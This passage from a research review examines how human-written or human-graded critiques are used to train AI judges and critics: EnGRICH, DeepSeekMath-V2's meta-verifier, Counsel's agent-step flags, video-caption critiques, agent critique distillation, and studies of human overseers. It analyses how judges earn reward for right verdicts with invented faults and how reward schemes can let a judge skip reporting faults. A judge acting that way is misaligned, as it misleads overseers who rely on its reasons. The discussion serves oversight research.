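Second attempts add about one point on average, mostly because of RewardBench 2, where removing them lowers the score by more than four points with either model. On that test, a judge gets credit only if it prefers the correct answer to each of three wrong ones, so one difficult comparison can lose it the whole question. The experiment doesn't show that the rubric makes the second attempt useful, because Li and colleagues compared guided attempts with no extra attempt. A ninth output without guidance might have recovered some of the same comparisons.

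### From no human critiques to 12,000

In another test, Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 comparisons and verdicts but used human reasons for 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 of them. The judge's accuracy, the quality of its critiques and the correctness of the generated rubrics all improved as that number rose. The paper plots these results without giving the values, but reports that gains appeared with even a small number of human critiques.

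The verifier hardly benefited from more human critiques, and Li and colleagues suggest that an untrained base model might serve as the verifier instead. This fits the results in R-Align, where comparing two explanations was easier than writing a good one. If an untrained model is enough, the human critiques matter mainly for deciding what a critique should mention.

The step from 0 to 3,000 human critiques also adds initial training for the rubric generator and the verifier, using rubrics and marks from Qwen3.7-Max, which is much more capable than either base model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from Qwen3.7-Max's ability and not from the human critiques. The later steps have the same problem to a lesser degree, because each one adds more of Qwen3.7-Max's work along with more human critiques.

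A useful control would have Qwen3.7-Max write rubrics for the same comparisons without seeing the human reasons. Comparing judges trained with those rubrics to judges trained with the original ones would directly measure what the human text contributes. If both did equally well, developers would have little reason to pay for human critiques.

### Low agreement with people's reasons

Li and colleagues measured critique quality in two ways, both on HelpSteer3 comparisons outside the training set. First, they measured the rate of spurious correctness with RM-NLHF's test of whether a critique's core arguments match the human ones. The critique reward lowered this rate from 34.2% to 28.1% with Qwen and from 25.8% to 17.1% with Gemma.

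The second measure splits the judge's critique into separate claims and matches them one to one with a list of human reasons. Its F1 score is

2 × total match score / (number of judge's claims + number of human reasons)

The critique reward raised this score from 14.5% to 18.2% with Qwen and from 15.0% to 19.4% with Gemma, but both scores are still very low. For example, if a judge makes six claims and the human list has four reasons, a score of 18% means the matches add up to 0.9, less than one full match.

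With the Gemma judge, about 83% of correct verdicts pass the looser test, but the stricter score is below 20%. The stricter score penalises every claim that isn't on the human list, including accurate ones, and, like Rationale Consistency, it has no human baseline. It is therefore better evidence that the critique reward helps than that four-fifths of the critique is wrong.

GPT-5.5 prepared the human lists, split up the critiques and decided what matched. It comes from a different company than the model that prepared the training rubrics, which reduces the risk that a judge scores well by copying one model's habits. But the study reports no human check of the rubrics, the marks or the final scores. The only human input is the original HelpSteer3 reasons and the verdicts in the datasets.

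The researchers also used the critiques to revise answers to mathematics, programming and general requests. EnGRICH's critiques led to larger improvements over a model's direct answers than the other judges' critiques did. But each judge first chose the two best answers out of eight, so some of the improvement may come from better choices rather than better critiques. The similar RM-NLHF experiment avoided this problem.

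### Policies trained with the judges

Finally, Li and colleagues used the Gemma judges to train copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 100 steps on HelpSteer3 requests. As in the RM-NLHF study, the judges ranked the policy's answers in double-elimination tournaments.

| Policy | IFEval (precise instructions) | AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) |
|---|---|---|---|
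| Before training | 84.84% | 39.63% | 15.24% |
| Outcome-only judge | 83.73% | 40.54% | 19.19% |
| Rationale Consistency judge | 83.55% | 40.21% | 18.87% |
| RM-NLHF judge | 84.10% | 40.43% | 19.74% |
| EnGRICH judge | 87.06% | 42.80% | 21.43% |

The IFEval result is the most informative because a program can check whether its instructions were followed, for example by counting words. The EnGRICH judge raised the policy's IFEval score by 2.2 points, while the other three judges lowered it slightly. Language models grade the other two tests, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for any of these scores.

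The judge with the Rationale Consistency reward again did no better than the outcome-only judge. The policy trained with it scored 0.3 points lower on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where Wang, Liu and colleagues had found a 7-point advantage. Their judge and policy were larger, and their outcome-only judge had no extra data.

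## DeepSeekMath-V2 and Counsel: experts grade critiques instead of writing them

RM-NLHF, Rationale Consistency and EnGRICH all start from reasons that people wrote. Correcting or grading a critique written by a model can be less work for an expert, because the expert only has to check the faults the model names instead of searching the whole answer.

### Digital Socrates: editing GPT-4's critiques

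In an early example, *Digital Socrates* (Gu, Tafjord and Clark, 2023) trained models to criticise the explanations that other models gave for their answers to multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. GPT-4 wrote the training critiques. Each critique names the explanation's main flaw, assigns it to one of eight types, suggests corrections and rates the explanation from 0 to 5.

People checked some of these critiques more closely than others:

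- Nobody checked 3,240 of them.
- Crowdworkers rated another 3,240 on a scale from 0 (bad) to 3 (very good).
- Two of the researchers rated 198 critiques, covering 31 questions, and rewrote the bad ones.

The Allen Institute for AI, which hosts the dataset, describes all 198 as human-edited, but the researchers revised only the bad ones, so some may still be GPT-4's own text.

The researchers fine-tuned two Llama 2 models on 2,032 unchecked critiques, then on 1,640 that crowdworkers had rated 2 or 3, and finally on the 198, for two passes. Crowdworkers then rated critiques of explanations for 270 new questions. They judged 92% of GPT-4's critiques good, compared with 82% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 75% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The critics were given the correct answer to each question, which makes flaws easier to find.

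Gu and colleagues don't report a version trained without the 198 expert critiques, so it's unclear what the editing added. The model was trained mostly to imitate GPT-4.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learns from experts' grades

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), experts contribute only scores. DeepSeek's system writes mathematical proofs. Many proofs have no final answer to check against an answer key, so training depends on a judge that reads the whole argument. The paper calls the judge a verifier and the meta-judge a meta-verifier.

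The training of the judge has five steps:

1. An earlier DeepSeek model writes proofs for problems from a set of 17,503 contest questions. Experts score a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
2. The judge learns to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score.
3. Experts grade the judge's critiques, again with 0, 0.5 or 1.
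4. A meta-judge learns to predict these grades.
5. The judge trains again, with the meta-judge's grade as part of its reward.

In step 2, the reward is

format × (1 − |judge's score − expert's score|)

Format is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. As in other outcome-only training, a judge that gives a flawed proof the right score earns full reward even if it invents the flaw. Step 5 therefore adds a third factor:

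format × (1 − |judge's score − expert's score|) × meta-judge's grade

Suppose an expert gives the £96 coat solution a 0, and a judge also gives it 0 but claims that 20% of 80 isn't 16. The judge earns 1 under the first formula, but it should earn 0 under the second because the fault it claims doesn't exist.

Experts grade each critique mainly on whether the faults it names are real. A critique gets 0 if all the faults are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if all the faults are real, the wording is accurate and the score it gives the proof follows from them. A critique that reports no faults counts as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors.

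The second formula gives these rewards for a proof that deserves 0.5, assuming that the meta-judge follows the rules correctly:

| Judge's critique | Judge's score | Closeness to expert's score | Meta-judge's grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports no faults | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Names only an invented fault | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names a real fault and an invented one | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
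| Names one real fault and misses another | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The judge does better by reporting no faults than by guessing the right score and inventing a reason. It also loses nothing for missing a second fault as long as its score is right. Only the expert's score for the proof discourages the judge from leaving faults unreported, most strongly when the flaw is fatal, because a judge that scores such a proof 1 earns no reward.

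### Better critiques, unchanged scores

On proofs held out from training, the average grade of the judge's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. R-Align also improved reasons much more than verdicts.

However, the meta-judge assigned those grades, and the judge had been trained to get high grades from it. Critiques that report no faults also tend to raise the average. Shao and colleagues don't report how experts would have graded the critiques before and after, or how many critiques the experts graded for training.

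Like the MetaRM in RM-NLHF, this meta-judge can score critiques of answers that nobody has explained. Unlike MetaRM, it learned from direct grades of critiques and writes out the problems it finds.

The judge then supplies rewards for a policy that writes a proof followed by a critique of it:

format × (0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × reward for the self-critique)

The reward for the self-critique combines the accuracy of the policy's own score with the meta-judge's grade. A policy that writes a worthless proof and scores it as perfect gets 0. If it identifies the real faults and scores the proof 0, it gets 0.24. A policy that writes a perfect proof and scores it as perfect gets 1.

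The finished model, run with a large amount of computing time, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to experts who marked its proofs. Shao and colleagues don't compare the model with a policy trained without the meta-judge, so we can't tell from these results how much the grading of critiques contributed.

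### Replacing the experts with repeated checks

As the policy improved, its errors became harder for experts to find. The researchers first gave the experts several of the judge's critiques of each proof, to point them to possible faults. They then automated the scoring:

1. The judge writes n critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a fault, the meta-judge makes m separate assessments. The critique counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
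3. The system looks at the critiques that give the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If the checks confirm no fault in any critique, the proof gets 1. In the remaining cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

This process replaced the experts entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no figure for the agreement and no values for n, m and k.

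Generating many critiques helps with errors that the judge sometimes detects. If one critique has a 10% chance of catching an error, 20 independent critiques have an 88% chance of catching it at least once. But one model writes all the critiques, so they aren't fully independent. If it never detects a certain kind of error, a proof with that error gets a score of 1 and the next judge learns to accept it.

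### What later proof judges changed

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) say in *QED-Nano* that the method is expensive and hard to reproduce, partly because it requires human judgments at several stages. They trained a small proof-writing policy without a specially trained judge. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and an existing open model used it to grade the proofs. But they had first trained the policy to imitate about 7,500 responses from DeepSeekMath-V2, so it still benefited indirectly from the experts' grades.

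*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the human work to spot checks. Three models made five judgments of each proof, and the researchers kept only proofs on which all five agreed. People then checked samples from 30 groups of these proofs, and the researchers discarded the 12 groups where people disagreed too often with the models. In the other 18, the models' labels matched human judgments 94.3% of the time on average. The checking took less than 100 hours, while labelling every proof by hand would have taken an estimated 1,200 or more.

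This saved expert time but left the judge's reasons unsupervised. Yang and colleagues reward only the verdict, and add a filter that rejects repetitive or garbled reasoning without checking the mathematics. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved results on judging proofs but not precision on problems with final answers. They concluded that models often reward style or procedure instead of validity.

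A formal proof checker can replace human labels entirely. For *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote each proof in ordinary language and as a formal version for Lean, a program that checks such proofs. Lean's results provided labels for 152,005 steps in 10,634 proofs. A judge trained on this data beat one trained on PRM800K, a large human-labelled dataset, on four of five tests. The labels mark where a proof fails but don't explain why, and they can be wrong when the error is only in the formal version. In an audit of the two most common types of mathematical error, Claude Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound for each type.

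*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returned to having experts write explanations. Experts with PhD-level training analysed whole proofs, separated fatal errors from repairable ones and suggested corrections. Because they recorded errors throughout each proof, a judge's score didn't depend on finding the first one, as it could in FindTheFlaws. A general-purpose model compared judges' critiques with these analyses, and its assessments agreed with experts' 96.7% of the time.

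These explanations showed that many correct verdicts had poor reasons behind them. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for acceptable reasons. Across all the models, requiring acceptable reasons lowered the average balanced F1, a score that combines accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, by 9 points.

Rewarding a judge for its reasons as well as its verdicts raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%, and its balanced F1 from 66.4 to 69.0. The test had only 94 proofs, so the judge rejected fewer than five more invalid proofs than before. Models also followed the experts' suggested corrections to repair flawed proofs, and adding about 1,200 repaired proofs to the training data raised the F1 score to 79.1, from 66.4 for the previous version. Much of that gain probably came from having more valid proofs to learn from, whatever their source.

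DeepSeek's approach assumes that checking a claimed error is easier than finding an error. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* by having the same model judge whole proofs and claims about errors in them. The model scored 0.68 at telling good proofs from bad ones and 0.90 at telling good error claims from bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

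The system therefore uses one component to propose as many errors as possible and another to check each one. Compared with a vote among several judgments, it cut the number of invalid solutions that people had to review by 46% on average, at the same limit on wrongly rejected valid solutions. Training the checker raised the reduction to 57%. The training labels came from a model with access to reference answers, not from experts.

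DeepSeek multiplies the rewards for verdicts and reasons. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *OmniVerifier-M1* that a weak judge then learns little about its reasons, because they count only when its verdict is right. Their judge, which assesses images, did better when it learned verdicts and reasons as separate tasks. EnGRICH uses second attempts to deal with the same shortage of correct verdicts.

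### Counsel: grading critiques of AI agents

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies expert grading to AI agents, whose work has less agreed standards of correctness than mathematical proofs do. These agents carry out tasks over many steps by calling tools, writing code or talking to a user. The agent runs come from two existing tests, one of customer service for a shop and one of data analysis.

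Judges built on open models examined each step of a run. They could see what had happened up to that point but not what came next. If a judge flagged an error, it also had to explain it. Three professional data scientists, each with more than ten years' experience, then read the full runs and gave every flag one of three labels:

| Label | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Spot on | The step contains an error and the explanation is sound | 555 |
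| Poor reasoning | The step contains an error but the explanation is wrong or inadequate | 289 |
| Should not have flagged | The step does not contain an error | 287 |

There is no label for a good explanation in the wrong place, because it would describe an error that doesn't exist.

The dataset has 225 runs and 1,131 labelled flags. All three annotators labelled the same 15 runs, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The other 210 runs each had one annotator.

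Of the 844 flags in the right place, about a third had poor explanations. Checking only whether a judge located the error would have missed this. The published counts give these results for each judge:

| Judge | Flags | Right step | Right step and sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 59% | 35% |
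| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 87% | 60% |

More reasoning made GPT-OSS-120B much more reliable. The paper's summary gives about 88% and 65% for the strongest judge. These figures are close to Qwen3's results on one group of customer-service runs but higher than Qwen3's overall results.

### Why the grades don't measure missed errors

The percentages in the table measure precision, not recall, so they don't show how many errors a judge missed. Annotators read only runs in which at least one judge had flagged an error, and graded only the flagged steps.

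Suppose a judge flags four steps in a run and three of them contain errors, so its precision is 75%. Its recall is 100% if the run has three errors in total, but 30% if it has ten. The annotators would give the same four labels in both cases.

Pisupati and colleagues chose this design to save annotators the time of searching the runs from scratch for missed errors. They point out that judges can still be compared, since the number of real errors is the same for all of them. Qwen3 had slightly higher precision than GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning effort, but it made 148 spot-on flags to GPT-OSS-120B's 250, so a developer who chose between them by precision alone would pick the judge that found fewer errors.

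Training on these labels alone could make a judge too cautious, because it would never lose reward for reporting no errors. DeepSeek's expert scores for whole proofs partly prevent this. Counsel's two tests automatically check whether the agent completed its task, which could serve a similar purpose, though they don't identify which step went wrong in a failed run.

In a small experiment, Pisupati and colleagues put 20 labelled critiques in the instructions of either a customer-service agent or a judge that could make the agent retry a step. They did not train a judge on the dataset. They tried spot-on critiques, faulty ones and a mixture. The only significant improvement came from giving the judge spot-on critiques alone. It was small, and one significant result in six comparisons could be luck.

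### What a grade, an edit and a fresh explanation cost and teach

Counsel's annotators took about 20 minutes to grade a customer-service run and 30 minutes to grade a data-analysis run. That comes to roughly 82 hours for the whole dataset, or a little over four minutes per flag, not counting the repeated labels. Much of that time presumably goes into reading the run, so a second critique of the same run should take less time to grade.

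By comparison, OpenAI's contractors took a median of 50 minutes to review a piece of code and write a critique by hand. The tasks are too different to compare exactly, and explaining a fault takes less time when the writer already knows it, for example because they inserted the bug themselves. Gu and colleagues don't report how long their edits took.

A grade also gives the judge less to learn from than an edit or a new explanation. If a judge claims that 20% of 80 isn't 16, a grade of 0 rules out that claim, but the judge has to find the right one by trying other critiques. An expert editing the critique could replace the claim with the real fault, and an expert writing a new explanation could name that fault even if the judge had found nothing wrong. Editors may be less likely than experts writing from scratch to add faults that a draft leaves out, and they may let weak wording stand. OpenAI's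 contractors rarely edited the model-written critiques they adopted in 2022.

A grader can confirm a real fault that no expert listed and give the judge full credit for finding it. RM-NLHF or R-Align may withhold reward in that case because they compare the critique with a written explanation. This advantage of grading matters most where experts overlook many errors, as in Cecil and Freedman's medical study. But the grader must be able to check the claim, and might accept a mistaken one that sounds convincing.

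A written explanation is easier to reuse than a grade because it can serve as the standard for any later critique of the same answer. Kong and colleagues needed only a general-purpose model to compare critiques with the explanation. A grade applies to one critique, and the judge writes different ones as it learns. DeepSeek therefore trained a meta-judge on the experts' grades so that it could grade new critiques, including critiques of new proofs, but any mistakes the meta-judge learned would affect those grades too.

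## Video captions and AI agents: what a useful critique contains

Writing an explanation takes an expert more effort than giving a grade, so its content matters. At a minimum, an explanation adds the name of the problem to the verdict. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested the effect of naming the problem, using simulated users who replied to answers containing planted errors. Gemini 3 Flash dealt with 81.7% of the errors without feedback, 84.9% when the user only wrote something like "Nope", and 90.9% when the user named the problem without giving the right answer.

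The difference was larger in *CriticGEC* (2026), a study of Chinese grammar correction. A model corrected text, then revised its corrections using feedback from a critic. Full critiques from a trained critic raised its score from 19 to 46 out of 100. When the feedback was only that the correction was wrong, the model found slightly more errors but made many more mistaken changes. Critiques from an untrained critic lowered the score.

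### A critique that has to produce the corrected caption

Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, collected critiques of video captions from people who mostly worked in film, motion design or games. The dataset covers about 4,000 clips, with separate captions for the subject, the scene, the motion, the position of things in the frame, and the camera. Each caption goes through these steps:

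1. Annotators label details that are easy to miss, such as a slight camera shake.
2. A model drafts a caption from the video and the labels.
3. An annotator writes a critique that says what is wrong or missing and how to fix it.
4. A model rewrites the caption, following the critique.
5. If the new caption still has errors, the annotator revises the critique and the model tries again.

The annotator uses the critique to correct the caption, so a vague or mistaken critique soon becomes apparent from the bad caption it produces. In one example, the draft describes an aircraft flying from left to right with a bulbous silver structure at its nose, leaving a cloud behind it. The critique points out that the aircraft flies from right to left, that the cloud was already there, and that the silver object is being dragged behind the tail. The new caption describes the aircraft towing the object away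 from the cloud.

Critiques averaged between 27 and 63 words, depending on the type of caption, and the work took about 15 minutes per clip. Untrained crowdworkers spent as long writing captions from scratch, but their captions were about a quarter of the length and contained more errors. The corrected captions still aren't perfect. For example, the caption of a diver ends by praising his athletic form, although the guidelines exclude subjective impressions.

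Cen and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the drafts, critiques and corrected captions. The same model learned to write captions, write critiques and tell corrected captions from drafts, so it serves as captioner, critic and reward model.

### Damaging good critiques in one respect at a time

To find out which properties of the critiques mattered, the researchers had language models damage them in three ways and repeated the training with each version:

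- False content: the model replaces one correct detail with a wrong one or adds a false complaint. "The man is wearing black, not white" might become "the man is wearing blue, not white".
- Missing errors: the model deletes one of the corrections.
- No repair advice: the model keeps the complaints but removes the fixes, leaving "the man is not wearing white".

The caption and critique scores in the table use BLEU-4, which measures how many words and phrases of up to four words a text shares with a reference. The middle column shows how often the model scored the corrected caption above the draft; guessing would give 50%.

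| Critiques used in training | Captions | Choosing the better caption | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' critiques, after a second check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Annotators' critiques, before the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| No repair advice | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Missing errors | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| False content | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro from the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |
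| None (trained on corrected captions only) | 12.0 | 50.9% | 5.5 |

False content in the critiques did the most harm on all three tasks, even though it usually affected only one detail per critique, while leaving out the repair advice removed every suggested fix. A captioner trained on critiques with false content did hardly better than one trained without critiques.

The types of damage overlap more than their labels indicate, because some of the harm in both rows comes from false approval. When a critique made only one point, the instructions for deleting a correction told the model to replace the whole critique with a statement that the caption was accurate. Critiques that consisted only of suggestions were replaced in the same way when the model removed the repair advice.

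The reward-model scores are also hard to explain. The labels for that task come from people's ratings of the captions, not from the critiques, yet accuracy fell from 89.8% to below chance. Training on false complaints about correct captions may have led the shared model to score correct captions too low. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers also rebuilt the corrected captions from the damaged critiques, which would have harmed all three tasks in another way. A critic trained without repair advice is bound to lose BLEU points, because the reference critiques contain the fixes. The fall in caption quality from 18.2 to 13.4 is better evidence that repair advice helps.

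The second check, in which experienced reviewers corrected the annotators' work, raised all three scores considerably. This comparison involves real human shortcomings rather than artificial ones. But the paper reports that 95% of captions were accurate after one round and only 5% needed a second reviewer's pass. It is hard to see how changing so few examples could raise the reward model's accuracy by almost 17 points.

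Training on good critiques helped the model, but it chose captions less accurately when it wrote its own critique first, averaging 79.6% compared with 89.8% when it answered directly. When generating captions, choosing the best of 16 fresh captions scored 25.1 BLEU, compared with 21.4 for the best of 16 revisions based on critiques.

Cen and colleagues also looked for repair advice in earlier datasets. They found that nearly half of the critiques Saunders and colleagues collected in 2022 gave too little information for an editor to improve the answer without returning to the source text. Examples include "The answer is incorrect" and "Describe him more". Cen and colleagues suggest this may be why such critiques don't consistently help in training. But a person with the passage at hand can often work out the fix, so these critiques may have suited the human readers in the 2022 study better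 than they suit a model that has to learn from them.

### Explaining an agent's mistakes

A corrected answer already shows how to fix the mistake, so an explanation might be unnecessary. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents that served airline and retail customers in τ²-Bench and bought products to a customer's specification in WebShop, a simulated online store.

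A student model first attempts the tasks. An expert, here Gemma 4 31B, then reviews every action. For each mistake, it writes one sentence on what was wrong, followed by the action the student should have taken. Suppose the student clicks "Buy Now" without choosing the colour the customer asked for. The training example contains everything up to and including that click, then a fixed message that a coach has flagged the action as a mistake. The student learns to follow this message with the expert's explanation and the corrected action. After training, the agent works without a coach and without being prompted to criticise itself.

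The researchers compared this with training on only part of the expert's response. Averaging the published success rates of the four student models gives:

| What the student learns to write after a mistake | τ²-Bench | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 40.7% |
| Corrected action, with the mistake removed from the context | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Corrected action, with the mistake left in | 52.7% | 52.2% |
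| Critique only | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Critique and corrected action | 57.1% | 62.0% |

Training on both the critique and the corrected action beat ordinary training on corrected actions in all eight comparisons, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Excluding one student's 27-point gain on WebShop, the average lead is 5.6 points. Training on critiques alone also beat training on corrected actions alone every time, with the mistake left in the context for both.

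The critique-only result may not cleanly separate explanation from repair. An agent that learns it should have chosen a colour before buying can largely infer what to do instead. Also, the paper's main text says that critique-only training left out the corrected action, but its appendix describes the critique as the expert's whole comment, which ends with that action.

Copying the expert's successful runs was less reliable. On τ²-Bench, it slightly beat the critiques for two of the three students. On WebShop, it cut success rates to 15–19%, below those of the untrained students, because the agents often kept searching until they ran out of turns without buying anything. They had apparently learned how the expert explored the store but not when to stop.

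The students also needed examples of what they were already doing right. Zeng and colleagues included correct actions in the training at a tenth of the weight given to mistakes. Leaving out the correct actions lowered one student's success rate on τ²-Bench from 60.3% to 53.2%.

### What the expert needs to know

The expert in these experiments had privileged information, meaning information that the student doesn't have when it acts. For τ²-Bench this included the reference actions, the scoring criteria and the simulated customer's hidden instructions. The expert also had detailed guidance on what counts as a mistake, such as changing the wrong order or skipping a required confirmation. Zeng and colleagues removed each kind of help and had the expert review the same student runs again. The trained students then had these success rates:

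| Help given to the expert | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged information and detailed guidance | 46.6% | 52.1% | 60.3% |
| Privileged information only | 40.1% | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| Detailed guidance only | 34.2% | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| Neither | 32.9% | 43.3% | 57.2% |

Removing the privileged information but keeping the detailed guidance lowered success by 7.5 percentage points on average. Removing only the guidance lowered it by 2.7 points, and most of that drop came from the weakest student. Both the expert and the student always had the airline's or shop's written rules, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of knowing them.

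The 7.5 points don't come only from better explanations. Without the reference actions, the expert may also have flagged the wrong steps or proposed the wrong corrections. Students trained on those comments still did better than untrained ones.

An expert who knows the answer can easily write an explanation that makes no sense to someone who doesn't. The WebShop instructions therefore forbid mentioning a "target" product and require the expert to justify each complaint from the customer's request and what is on the screen. For example, the expert can write "I searched without the requested colour", which describes a mistake the student can avoid, instead of "This is not the target product", which would teach it nothing it could use in another shop.

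An expert who has the answer still needs to compare it with the student's work. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) gave a model the reference solution to a problem and measured how this changed the probabilities it assigned to each word of a wrong solution. The probabilities hardly changed at the errors. The researchers then had critics use the same reference to quote each faulty sentence and explain the fault. GPT-5.2 quoted a sentence close to a real error in 57% to 67% of wrong solutions, and the small model that had written the solutions did so in about a fifth.

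The probabilities did change at the errors with GPT-5.2's critiques as context. When the researchers supplied only part of each critique, the quotation mainly helped locate the error and the reason mainly helped correct it.

Seeing the answer may help the student much less than it helps the critic. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student rewrites its failed mathematics solutions using a critique and the reference answer. The critic could see the answer in every comparison. Leaving out the student's copy of the answer lowered the trained student's average score by 0.85 points, while leaving out the critique lowered it by 5.90. With the answer alone, the student probably learned to state the result without working out how to reach it. However, replacing both the critique and the answer with generic feedback lowered the score by only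 1.46 points, so much of the benefit may come from having the student try again. Each comparison rests on one training run.

### When the critic writes the code

Repair advice can become so specific that the critic does the student's work. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, studied critics that read a coding agent's work every five or ten steps and advise it on what to do next. Unlike the students in the previous experiments, the coding agents receive no training. The critics are trained to imitate critiques from Claude Opus 4.6.

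The researchers wrote two sets of instructions. One asks for detailed advice on how to recover from each error. The other limits the critic to a sentence or two about strategy, such as whether the agent is repeating itself or relying on an unsupported assumption, and forbids code. The table shows how many of 500 real software issues two agents resolved with each kind of critic:

| Critic | Advice | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
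|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | High-level | 26.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Detailed | 40.6% | 48.0% |
| Trained critic, 8 billion parameters | High-level | 13.8% | 25.2% |
| Trained critic, 8 billion parameters | Detailed | 12.6% | 24.6% |

Detailed advice from Claude worked best, partly because the agents copied it. In 23 of the 50 issues that Gandhi and colleagues examined, at least 30% of the lines in the agent's final code came directly from the critic. With high-level advice, this happened once. In one case, Claude wrote out a function before and after the repair, and the agent reproduced both. In another, Claude suggested either changing some existing classes or adding a new one. The agent chose the new class, wrote 46 lines of code around it and failed.

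Copying a good repair is fine if the aim is to fix software. But a critic that supplies the code must be able to solve the task, so this approach is poorly suited to supervising systems more capable than the critic. The success of the detailed advice is also weak evidence that an agent understood the criticism.

The trained critics did slightly better with high-level advice. Gandhi and colleagues argue that a small model can learn to recognise a bad strategy more easily than it can learn to write the right code. But the difference was only six issues out of 500 for one agent and three for the other, which is too small to settle whether high-level advice is better. In the part of the training data for which the paper gives counts, the critics also had more high-level examples to learn from (4,532, compared with 3,135 detailed ones).

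High-level advice still has to be specific enough to follow. A language model judged 67% of Claude's high-level critiques both correct and specific, compared with 29% for a critic trained to imitate them. Another 53% of the trained critic's advice was broadly right but too vague. The researchers then trained the 4-billion-parameter critic to prefer correct and clear advice, and the number of resolved issues rose for all six agents they tested. Critics also don't always keep strategy separate from code as instructed. One trained critic named the file and line of a problem, although its teacher had been told not to say where to look.

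### Briefing people instead of models

These results suggest that experts should put accuracy first. An expert should check each complaint, look for further errors, quote the faulty passage and explain the cause. Suggested fixes are worth requesting when the expert can get them right and the learner has to produce the corrected answer. They are less suitable when the critic is weaker than the system it supervises, or when researchers want to know whether that system can find the fix itself.

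The video workflow can also check a critique while the expert is still working, by having a model use it to repair the answer. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH used revisions to test their judges, but only after training. A successful repair doesn't prove that the explanation is sound, since a capable model may fix an error despite a poor critique, or copy a solution.

The finding that detailed guidance matters little is the least likely to hold for human experts. The expert in the agent study was a language model that could apply its instructions consistently to thousands of actions, and even the shortest instructions asked it to say what was wrong and what should have happened instead. In the video project, new annotators needed one and a half to three months of paid training before they reliably labelled the basic visual features. Cen and colleagues describe this training as their largest cost.

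The best kind of feedback also depends on how much time people have to give it. *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for people to correct a model's descriptions. Detailed written feedback and precise corrections of individual words produced the most accurate models, but yes-or-no judgments also worked well and took much less time. When people's time is limited, a developer may therefore do better to collect short judgments of many answers and full explanations of a few.

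Privileged information raises a different problem with people. A specialist may already know the answer, and one who doesn't could benefit from a reference solution, as the medical professionals who missed most errors in Cecil and Freedman's study might have. But a reference solution can be wrong, and an expert who receives one may stop checking and write a plausible case for it, much as Gemini had to defend every recorded verdict in R-Align. The agent study doesn't test this risk, because the benchmark used the same reference actions to decide whether the agent had succeeded.

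## Human overseers: experiments on confirmation bias and planted errors

A critique that helps a model learn may not help a person who has to approve or reject an answer. An experiment can test whether critiques are accurate, whether people accept the good ones and reject the bad ones, or whether a critic trained on expert explanations helps people more than a critic without that training. Few experiments test more than one of these.

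OpenAI's contractors found more flaws in summaries and code when they had a model's critiques. Most later experiments ask people for a verdict instead of a list of flaws, and their results are less encouraging.

### Knowing the answer or copying the model

In the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with an unreliable assistant did better than either the assistant or people working alone. The team suggested that cross-examining the assistant had helped. *Confirmation bias*, presented by Recchia and six co-authors at the AAAI conference in 2026, reanalyses the transcripts and offers a less flattering explanation.

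On general-knowledge exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.52 messages when their final answer was right and 5.60 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model had the same pattern. The researchers suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the assistant's answers on the rest.

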